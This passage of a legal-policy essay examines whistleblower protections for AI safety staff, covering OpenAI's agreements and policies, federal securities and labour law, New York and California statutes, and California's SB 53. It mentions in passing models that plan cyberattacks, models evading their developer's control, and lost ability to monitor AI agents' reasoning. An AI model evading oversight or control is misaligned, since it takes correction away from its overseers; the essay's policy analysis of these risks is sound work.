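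In some ways these terms are fairer than those of the General Release. OpenAI pays the arbitrator, and the employee pays no more than it would cost to file a case in court. The arbitrator must explain the decision in writing. But each side can question only three fact witnesses under oath before the hearing, unless the arbitrator allows more. That may be too few when an employee has to find out what several managers knew and said. Employees also cannot combine their cases, and a finding against OpenAI in one employee's case does not bind it in another's. If the company fired three colleagues on the same day for the same reason, each would have to prove the same facts separately.

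Companies can also use arbitration to silence people. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, published a critical book about the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book. Transformer reports that at a London event in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook.

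OpenAI's lawyers evidently know how to make a document binding. The company is bound by its arbitration agreement once it issues it, even without signing, and the agreement states that disclaimers in the company's handbooks and policies do not affect it. The agreement also prohibits retaliation, but only against people who file a claim with an agency or use their rights under federal labour law. If OpenAI wanted staff to be able to enforce its whistleblowing policy, it could add similar wording there.

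### An illustrative clause

A promise that an employee could realistically enforce needs to settle at least seven things:

1. Which speech it covers, including who may hear it and whether the speaker may use non-public information.
2. Which harms it forbids. Dismissal is not the only one. Jacob Hilton warned in June 2024 that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. A company can also interfere with equity.
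3. Whether former staff can enforce it.
4. How the company can change it. Paragraph 19 of OpenAI's General Release replaced every earlier agreement with the employee except those on confidentiality and inventions. It would have wiped out a promise of non-retaliation made on hiring while keeping the duty of secrecy.
5. Who has to prove why the company acted.
6. Who decides the dispute.
7. Who pays the lawyers, and how much a successful employee recovers.

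A short version might read as follows. It is only an illustration, and a lawyer would want to define many of the words.

> 1. The Company will not dismiss, sue or otherwise harm the Employee, or cancel their vested equity or restrict its sale, because the Employee in good faith (a) raised a safety concern inside the Company; (b) criticised the Company using public information; (c) gave a government body, or an evaluator named in the Appendix, non-public information about a serious risk to the public; or (d) made that risk public after waiting 60 days for the recipient to act.
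> 2. Paragraph 1(c) covers only what the recipient needs to assess the risk. Paragraph 1(d) does not cover model weights, source code or instructions for causing harm.
> 3. If the Company takes any such action within two years of the Employee's speech, it will give specific written reasons within ten days. It must prove that it would have done the same if the Employee had said nothing.
> 4. These promises continue after the Employee leaves and bind the Company's successors. Only a document that the Employee signs can change them, and the Company will not make pay or equity conditional on that signature.
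> 5. The Employee may choose a court or an arbitrator. The Company will pay the arbitrator and the first $100,000 of the Employee's legal costs, whoever wins.
> 6. If the Company breaks these promises, it will pay for lost earnings and lost equity. If it prevented a sale, the Employee may require it to buy the units at the price in that sale plus 10% a year.

Paragraph 5 makes the company pay the employee's legal costs, win or lose, because of a rule in California's Civil Code. If the company had to pay only when the employee won, the rule would also let it recover its own costs when the employee lost, and few people would sue OpenAI at that risk.

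Paragraph 6 avoids a dispute over what a missed sale was worth. Suppose the company keeps someone from selling $2 million of units, and the price halves over the next two years. That person could make the company buy the units for $2.42 million. If the price had tripled instead, the person would keep the units.

A no-retaliation clause is hard to apply when the company says it fired an employee for leaking. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it did not say what he had disclosed or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying he believes the real reason was his warnings about losing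 the ability to monitor what AI agents think. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

If Korbak's contract had contained the clause, OpenAI would have had ten days to tell him in writing what he had done wrong. The company prefers to keep employment matters private, but it could give him reasons without publishing them. If the Appendix named METR, paragraph 1(c) would protect him for sharing information about a serious risk without authorisation, but not for sharing unrelated product plans. If OpenAI proved that he had leaked such plans and that it would have fired an uncritical colleague for the same leak, the dismissal would stand; otherwise, he would win.

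The clause gives less protection to someone who goes directly to the press. It would not protect a researcher for giving a reporter a confidential test result on the first day, because the regulator or evaluator would have had no chance to act. The 60-day wait is a compromise and would be too long if the danger were a week away.

### What the published policies promise

OpenAI's (2024) Raising Concerns Policy, published that October, was the first whistleblowing policy a frontier AI company made public. OpenAI promised not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern proved unsubstantiated. The policy also allowed staff to report to government agencies. OpenAI made no promises about public statements, former employees or equity. A manager who retaliated might be disciplined, but the policy provided no compensation for the victim.

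The January 2026 version is 13 pages long and much better. OpenAI (2026) defines retaliation as "any adverse action" it takes because someone used their rights under the policy. The definition includes subtle treatment such as isolating a person, and is probably broad enough to cover equity, which the policy does not mention. Staff can raise AI safety concerns that involve no lawbreaking, and can go to regulators or Congress without telling the company first. OpenAI also writes that it "will protect you from Retaliation for raising concerns in good faith", which sounds more like a promise than the 2024 wording and might help an employee under *Guz*.

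Outside the European Union, OpenAI's policy does not protect public statements. OpenAI lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct, along with other unauthorised disclosures to third parties. Its list of outside authorities contains only government bodies, so telling METR more than the company has authorised could also count as misconduct. The policy neither forbids nor protects criticism based on public information. OpenAI mentions only in the EU appendix that the law sometimes protects disclosure to the media, and it expressly includes former employees only there.

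AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its 2024 policy, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them and called it the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. But AIWI also found no appeal process and no binding language to make the promise enforceable beyond what statutes already require. It thought that standard at-will disclaimers had probably overridden the 2024 promises. That may be slightly too pessimistic for California, where courts do not automatically enforce such disclaimers, but an employee would be taking a big risk by relying on that. The new policy also does not settle who has to prove the motive for retaliation, who pays the lawyers or what the victim receives, and it does not limit OpenAI's power to change it.

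In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers only suspected breaches of its responsible scaling policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that staff can report anonymously to the officer responsible for the scaling policy, or to the company's president if the complaint concerns that officer. Anthropic regards raising such concerns internally as legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law or contract it had in mind. That protection does not extend to public statements. Anthropic also committed to monitoring the system and having outsiders review it, which no other frontier developer had publicly done. This could reveal whether people who use the system face retaliation, but it does not give them a legal claim.

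In January 2026 AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their whistleblowing policies. xAI said its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees", according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). That is a poor reason, because people deciding whether to work there might want to read the policy. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, also scored the quality of eight companies' policies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Three companies scored 10 for protecting reports to specialised AI safety bodies, and the other five scored zero. Only two scored above zero for protecting people who report that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public.

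### Why companies keep their discretion

Secrecy is the reason companies give most often. In a note published with its new policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and adds that its technology has implications for national security. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. That worry justifies an exception like the one in paragraph 2 of the clause, but not a power to fire someone for criticising published safety reports.

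Companies also want to be able to change their rules as the business changes, which is why the majority in *Asmus* sided with Pacific Bell. AI companies change unusually fast, and a rule that names particular teams or evaluators could be out of date within a year. They could keep the reporting procedure in a policy, which they can revise freely, and put only the promise not to retaliate in a contract.

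The cost of disputes is a stronger objection. OpenAI notes in its policy that people can disagree about AI safety in good faith, and that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's satisfaction. Under the illustrative clause, an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could raise a safety concern, then make the company justify the dismissal to an arbitrator and pay $100,000 for the employee's lawyer. Some people would do this, though the company could limit the damage by recording performance problems as they arise. The expense would be small for a company as large as OpenAI, but a start-up with 20 employees might reasonably want a lower figure.

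## What general US whistleblower law covers and leaves out

An AI researcher whose contract has no promise of non-retaliation must rely on the law. No single American law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, says there are about 60 federal whistleblower laws, according to TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*. Each covers its own subject, such as meat safety or tax evasion. A few protect warnings of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. Bullock and Arnold point out that railway workers, for instance, may report "hazardous safety or security conditions". No such federal law covers AI, so the researcher has to fit the concern into a law written for something else.

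The researcher whose test showed that a new model would plan cyberattacks might work for a privately held company that broke no law by releasing the model and has not lied to anyone about it. If the researcher reported the result to a manager, the SEC or a journalist, the company might then fire them.

### Reports of fraud on investors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after an accounting scandal destroyed the energy company Enron. Section 806, which OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* reproduces, forbids retaliation by companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, and by subsidiaries whose results appear in their accounts. It therefore protects Google DeepMind's American staff through Alphabet, but generally not staff at private developers.

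The employee must reasonably believe that they are reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a violation of federal law against defrauding shareholders. They may report it to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, or Congress. The list does not include newspapers, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the act did not protect two auditors whom Boeing fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

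An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can usually take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who wins gets the job back, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The company cannot make employees waive these rights or take such claims to private arbitration.

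The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides more back pay but protects fewer people. Its retaliation provision, § 78u–6 of the U.S. Code, applies to any "employer", including private companies. Employees can go straight to court, generally within six years, and those who win get double their lost pay. However, the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given the SEC information about a violation of securities law.

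Paul Somers lost his case because of that definition. Digital Realty Trust fired Somers, a vice-president, after he told senior managers about possible securities violations, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. Because he had not told the SEC, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 in February 2018 that the act's ban on retaliation did not protect him, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*.

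The law firm Davis Polk (2018) noted that employees who report only to their managers can still use Sarbanes-Oxley, but that act usually does not apply to private AI companies. Dodd-Frank protects only employees who report to the SEC. Someone at a private AI company who tells only a manager that the company is deceiving its investors therefore usually has no claim under either act. Companies say they want to hear about problems first, but Dodd-Frank gives their staff a good reason to go to the SEC before anyone else.

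Dodd-Frank also created the SEC's awards for useful information. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower gets between 10% and 30% of the money collected. A $20 million penalty would mean an award of $2 million to $6 million, comparable to the equity that some OpenAI staff stood to lose by speaking out. A whistleblower with a lawyer can submit the tip anonymously but must give their name before being paid.

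Neither act helps the researcher in the example, because releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards is not in itself a fraud.

### The ban on impeding reports to the SEC

Under Rule 21F-17, which the SEC added in 2011, no person "may take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, in the eCFR, lists enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, as examples. There is an exception for some information from a lawyer's representation of a client.

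A company can break this rule without firing or silencing anyone. Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, did so through its severance agreements, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing employees signed agreements that let them talk to the SEC but made them give up any award for doing so. The SEC knew of nobody who had kept quiet as a result, and of no attempt by Foot Locker to enforce the clause, but it still found a violation because the clause took away a reason to report. Foot Locker had begun removing the clause before the SEC contacted it, but had missed some of its templates.

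The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over a similar waiver in its exit agreements.

Enforcement has been uneven. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Its settlement with Foot Locker was the first of this kind since January 2025 (Debevoise, *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker*, 2026). Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 for each agreement, which Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) calls a significant drop from many earlier penalties. A large AI developer could easily pay a fine of that size, but it might be concerned about the publicity.

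Only the SEC enforces Rule 21F-17, so an employee who signed an illegal clause gets no compensation under it. The rule also covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. A contract that barred staff from telling the Department of Homeland Security about a model that plans cyberattacks would not break the rule.

### The 2024 complaint against OpenAI

OpenAI's exit agreement led to the best-known attempt to use Rule 21F-17 against an AI company. One or more anonymous whistleblowers hired Kohn's firm, which filed a formal complaint with the SEC and then, on 1 July 2024, sent a letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, said the firm wanted a full investigation of the agreements and of any misconduct they might have kept employees from revealing. The Washington Post broke the story on 13 July. Senator Chuck Grassley's office then gave the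 letter to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

The letter made four main accusations:

1. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
2. Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
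3. Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
4. Staff had to waive payments that Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers.

The letter also cited a criminal law against harming someone for giving law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal crime. Violators can face up to ten years in prison, but only a prosecutor can bring charges under it.

The complaint covered several kinds of agreement, including those people signed to get a job at OpenAI. Its first accusation fits the leaked General Release fairly poorly, because paragraph 5 expressly let people give information to any state or federal agency. The second fits better, because paragraph 12 forbade disclosing proprietary information without written consent from the chief operating officer and made no exception for agencies. A lawyer would probably conclude that paragraph 5 overrode paragraph 12, but an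 employee reading paragraph 12 might not. Paragraph 14 also required employees to promptly notify OpenAI's human resources department of any court or agency order to speak, so someone who received an SEC subpoena would have had to warn the company under investigation. The third accusation plainly fits paragraph 10.

The fourth concerns paragraph 5, where the employee waived "any monetary or other recovery" if a government agency pursued claims on their behalf. Foot Locker's clause is the closest match among the SEC's recent cases, but its employees gave up "any award", including one from a proceeding they had started themselves. OpenAI could argue that its sentence covered only money an agency wins for a particular worker, such as compensation for discrimination. When the SEC punishes a company for misleading investors, it does not act on the whistleblower's behalf, and it pays any whistleblower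 award from its own fund.

That is a reasonable argument about what the sentence meant, but it is less convincing as a defence under Rule 21F-17, where the issue is whether a clause discourages reports. Most people without a lawyer would think the sentence let them talk to the SEC but not get paid for it.

OpenAI first responded that it had made "important changes" to its departure process to remove non-disparagement terms. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how often since 2023 employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The second question matters because any such request would suggest that staff thought they needed permission.

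A spokesperson replied that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that in May the company had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees". The second claim is broader than the May announcement, which left out mutual agreements. Neither statement addressed the waiver of recovery or the need for consent. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that OpenAI had not yet given Grassley's staff the documents they requested in July.

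No outcome of the complaint is publicly known. The SEC does not normally confirm investigations, so its silence does not mean it rejected the complaint. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it would have until early 2029 for agreements signed in early 2024. At Foot Locker's rate, 500 illegal agreements would cost OpenAI only $500,000.

### State statutes

California's section 1102.5 covers far more subjects than the securities laws. It protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals a violation of a statute or of a local, state or federal regulation. They may tell a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The section also prohibits company policies that prevent such reports, according to Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021).

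California's whistleblower law has good remedies. An employer may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages, according to Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice*. Seyfarth also lists damages and a $10,000 civil penalty, and a court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees. But the law does not stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*), so a researcher who reports a suspected crime should leave out the model's training methods unless the report needs them.

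The researcher in the example has no violation to report. But if the company had advertised the model as safe after it failed the test, the researcher could reasonably suspect false advertising, and a report to a manager or an agency would qualify for protection. California's newer law on frontier AI may also make it a violation to break some safety commitments.

New York law is more useful to someone who has a danger to report but no violation of law. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects an employee who tells a supervisor or public body about a practice that they reasonably believe "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Under the text on FindLaw, the employee does not also have to believe that the practice breaks the law.

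Until January 2022, New York law protected employees only if they reported a violation that also created such a danger (Bond, Schoeneck & King, *Old Labor Law Section 740*). In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), the New York Appellate Division required proof that the employer had actually broken the law. Without that proof, the researcher would have lost even with an honest and reasonable belief that the release was illegal.

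The current law also covers former employees and many independent contractors. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, a term that does not include journalists. Notice is not required if the employee reasonably fears, for instance, an imminent and serious danger to the public. Employees have two years to sue and can win reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees, plus punitive damages if the retaliation was malicious or wilful.

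Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect reports of illegality, but the Illinois statute also covers substantial and specific dangers. Either law could help researchers in its state, but most staff at the leading developers work in California.

### Labour law and trade secrets

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they are in a union. They can speak to each other, to the government and sometimes to the press, which makes it the only law in this section that regularly protects public statements. An employee has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which can order reinstatement and back pay. The act excludes supervisors, so the head of a safety team may have no protection.

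Federal labour law may not protect an AI researcher who warns about danger to the public rather than about working conditions. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building, because they were concerned for the patients and not about their own working conditions. A researcher worried that strangers will use a model to attack a power grid is in much the same position. Criticising the product is also risky. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who, during a pay dispute, handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning the dispute.

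The act is more useful to employees who jointly demand better terms for themselves. The four current OpenAI employees who anonymously signed the Right to Warn letter were arguably doing this, since its demands about non-disparagement and equity concerned their own conditions of employment. If they were not supervisors, they may have had more protection than they realised. They would still have been taking a considerable risk, because they could have been fired and only then had the chance to argue their case before the board.

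The board has also applied the act to exit agreements. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), it decided that an employer breaks the law merely by offering severance that requires employees to accept broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. But board majorities change with the presidency, and new majorities often overturn old decisions.

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects people who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking from trade-secret liability, which gives them a defence if their employer sues. A whistleblower who sues for retaliation can also use the secret in court if they file it under seal. But 1833(b) does not itself create a right to sue the employer, and the company may still fire the whistleblower unless another statute forbids it.

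Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in any contract with staff about confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. If a company does neither and later sues that employee under the federal trade-secret statute, it cannot recover extra damages or its legal fees, which is a mild penalty. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* lists this law among those OpenAI's agreements allegedly broke. Paragraph 12 of the General Release has no such notice, though it refers to a separate confidentiality agreement that might contain one.

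The researcher's report to the SEC would not qualify for the immunity, because they do not suspect a violation. If the test result was a trade secret, the company could sue them as well as fire them.

### Whether catastrophic risk is enough

Kohn was more optimistic about existing protection than the statutes surveyed here suggest. In June 2024 he told TechTarget that about 45 states, including California, recognise the public-policy exception to at-will employment. He said employees can use it without proving an actual violation, and that it should cover an AI developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact".

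Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, told the same publication that federal law would offer such a person little protection unless they could connect the concern to an existing statute. For example, if a company lied to investors about the risks of its AI, an employee might be protected for reporting the lie but not for reporting the catastrophic risk itself.

These views are compatible, since Kohn was talking mostly about state law and Rapp about federal law. Rapp was right about federal law, and employees have slightly less protection than his example implies because, under *Digital Realty*, an employee of a private company who reports the lie only to a manager has no claim under Dodd-Frank.

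Kohn's view is harder to reconcile with the cases. The most similar is *Geary v. United States Steel* (1974). George Geary sold steel pipe and thought a new product for use under high pressure was dangerous because the company had not tested it enough. His superiors told him to sell it anyway. He took his concern to a vice-president, and the company withdrew the product and then fired him. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled against him, partly because judging product safety was not his job and he had bypassed his superiors. He had not identified any law that the company broke by selling the pipe.

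An AI safety researcher has a better argument than Geary, because finding dangers is their job. But Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, lost her case despite her expertise. She had refused to work on a medicine for infants because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court accepted that public policy could sometimes come from a professional code of ethics as well as from legislation, but it ruled against her. The judges saw a disagreement between doctors about a drug that the company could not test on people without the government's approval. AI researchers have no equivalent of the medical profession's code, and a court might see a dispute over whether a model's safeguards are adequate as the same sort of disagreement.

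California case law is more favorable to employees, but an employee's complaint must still rest on a law. Richard Green inspected parts at a company that supplied Boeing, and complained to his managers that it was shipping parts that had failed inspection. After the company dismissed him, the California Supreme Court let him sue, in *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998). No statute dealt directly with his complaint, but federal aviation regulations did, and the court accepted those as a source of public policy. Kohn was right that an employee need not prove a violation, since Green's reasonable suspicion was enough. But Green won because regulations governed the safety of aircraft parts, and in 2024 nothing similar governed the release of an AI model.

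Kohn's best reply would be that California's strict laws against hacking express a policy against cyberattacks. A judge might be sympathetic after a model had helped someone shut down a hospital. But those laws forbid breaking into computers, and a court would have to read them much more broadly to find a policy against selling a model that other people might misuse. A researcher would be unwise to risk their career on a court doing that.

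The exception would be valuable if it applied, because it doesn't limit protection to reports made to a fixed list of recipients, and an employee who wins can recover damages for emotional distress and sometimes punitive damages. But it varies a great deal between states. New York's highest court refused to adopt it in 1983, in the case of an employee who said he lost his job for reporting $50 million of accounting manipulation. New York's protection for people who warn of danger therefore comes from its legislature.

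### One warning under each law

The table shows whether each law would protect the researcher who reports only that a lawful model is dangerous.

| Law | Tells a manager | Tells the SEC | Tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | No | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | No | No | No |
| California section 1102.5 | No | No | No |
| California's public-policy exception | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
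| New York section 740, for staff who work there | Yes, if the danger is specific enough | Yes, usually after notifying the company | No |
| National Labor Relations Act | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Trade-secret immunity | Not needed | No | No |

Rule 21F-17 would not help either, because the researcher is not reporting a possible securities violation.

Now suppose the company told investors that the model had passed the test, and the researcher reports this lie. Reporting is much safer for the researcher in this case, even though the model is no more dangerous than before. If they go to the SEC, Dodd-Frank and section 1102.5 both protect them, the trade-secret immunity applies, and the company may not use a contract to stop them. If they tell only a manager, they are left with the protection of section 1102.5. They would still have very little protection for going to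 a journalist.

### What changes when a developer lists its shares

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 brought its staff under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley. The section applies once a company has registered its securities or must file regular reports with the SEC, so preparing to list is not enough. Dodd-Frank and Rule 21F-17 already applied to Anthropic when it was private.

The biggest gain is for people who report fraud to a manager. An Anthropic employee in Paul Somers's position would now have a federal claim without having reported to the SEC. The law would also protect them if they went to Congress, and Anthropic could not force their claim into arbitration. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 806 also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. Someone at a private firm that tests models for Anthropic may therefore have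 a claim if their employer punishes them for reporting fraud by Anthropic.

A listed company also makes many more statements that could prove false. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reports that in 2026 a group of state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise the registration documents for OpenAI's planned offering. They were concerned with conflicts of interest and executives' transactions, not dangerous models. But such filings also describe the main risks to the business, and for an AI developer those would normally include the failure of its safeguards.

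The more openly an AI developer discloses the general dangers of its models, the harder it may be for its employees to use section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A company that tells investors its models could cause a catastrophe has not deceived them about that risk, so an employee who repeats the warning is not reporting fraud.

A filing can mislead investors, however, if it describes something as a possibility when the company knows it has already happened. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue Alphabet on this basis. Google had found a flaw that exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+, but Alphabet's reports continued to refer investors to general warnings about such problems. Suppose a listed AI developer writes that its safeguards "may not" prevent cyberattacks, when its managers know the safeguards failed last month's test. A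 researcher could reasonably believe that this misleads investors, at least if the model matters to the company's revenue.

The wording of the researcher's report would then matter. Emailing a manager that "our filing tells investors this might happen, and it already has" would probably count as reporting a fraud, even without naming a statute. But a safety expert with no legal training may well write "this model could get people killed" instead, which does not obviously report a fraud.

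## State laws for frontier AI developers

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has given some AI safety staff in the state the right to warn of a danger without first finding a law that their employer has broken. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, but only the Illinois law mentions whistleblowers.

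### Whom and what SB 53 protects

The whistleblower rules in SB 53 apply to a "frontier developer", which is anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, the rules protect only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a catastrophe that the model helped cause, a loss of control that injures someone, and a theft of model weights that leads to injury or property damage. A person who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, and a security engineer who guards the weights probably does too. Contractors and outside auditors do not qualify, and Gantt finds it unclear which other employees do.

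The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

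- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

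SB 53 protects safety employees who report violations of the law, regardless of how much harm the violation could cause. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If a company skips a test it promised in its framework, a safety employee can report this even if the model turns out to be harmless. AIWI had warned in 2025 that staff who reported a breach of a voluntary scaling policy had no protection, and SB 53 now protects such reports when the promise is in the published framework. But each company writes its own framework and can make it vague enough to be hard to violate. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

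Safety employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public. An employee who reports a violation to that office can rely on section 1102.5, but one who reports only a danger cannot. The list also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR.

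### Contracts, anonymous reports and remedies

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a contract or policy that prevents these disclosures. Because the ban covers enforcement, it should also apply to agreements signed before 2026. A safety employee's confidentiality agreement therefore cannot stop them from sending a worrying test result to the attorney general. The company may still forbid them to show it to a reporter. The law also does not ban non-disparagement clauses in general.

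SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If a military contract required secrecy about a model, the company could argue that its staff had no right under SB 53 to tell the attorney general about the model.

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than reasonable cause. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The Right to Warn letter had called for such a process to reach regulators and independent experts too.

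An employee who sues for retaliation has to prove only that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the company's decision. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can order the company to pay a winning employee's legal fees.

The employee can also ask for a temporary order before the case ends. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could be especially useful to someone excluded from a tender offer, because a court may find it easier to keep them in the sale than to calculate later how much they lost by missing it.

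SB 53's whistleblower section does not mention back pay or damages, though it preserves remedies under other state laws, and a court might award damages anyway. It offers no reward for information. The act's civil penalties of up to $1 million cover failures such as not publishing or not following a framework, but not retaliation.

### Why SB 53 covers fewer people than SB 1047

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have protected many more people. It covered all of a developer's employees, including corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. SB 53 applies a similar job requirement to employees. SB 1047 also set a lower damage threshold of $500 million, referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, and included other grave harms of comparable severity.

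SB 53 protects reports to a wider range of recipients than SB 1047, which covered disclosures to the attorney general and the state's Labor Commissioner. SB 53 adds federal authorities and managers. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the new law for protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights.

In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for regulating models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. He did not object to the whistleblower provisions. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes SB 53 as a "strategic shift" after complaints that the vetoed bill was heavy-handed. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

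The heading of the February 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentioned whistleblowers and a public computing cluster but not the safety frameworks. According to LawAI, an early version protected contractors as well as employees and set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. LawAI thought even that version was clearly written to minimise controversy. The final act halved the threshold but protected fewer workers.

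The wish to avoid controversy may explain the change, but it doesn't justify giving an engineer less protection than a safety evaluator. The best argument for the difference is that safety staff usually understand the risks best, and that protecting fewer people would lead to fewer mistaken reports and lawsuits. But mistaken reports would do limited harm, because SB 53 protects only reports made to managers and officials, who can check them in private.

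### Three people at a California developer

Suppose the safety evaluator from the earlier example, who found that a new model would plan and carry out cyberattacks, reports this to the attorney general. The evaluator's job and choice of recipient both meet SB 53's requirements.

It is harder to show that the danger meets the law's definition. An attack on critical infrastructure could easily cause more than $1 billion of damage, but the model must carry it out with "no meaningful human oversight". The model probably meets this condition if a criminal types one instruction and it does the rest, but the company could argue otherwise if the criminal directs every step. The definition covers expert help to a person building a biological weapon, but not to a person planning a cyberattack. The evaluator should therefore explain how much of the attack the model could do alone. If the company's framework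 promised stronger safeguards before release, the evaluator could instead report a violation and avoid this argument.

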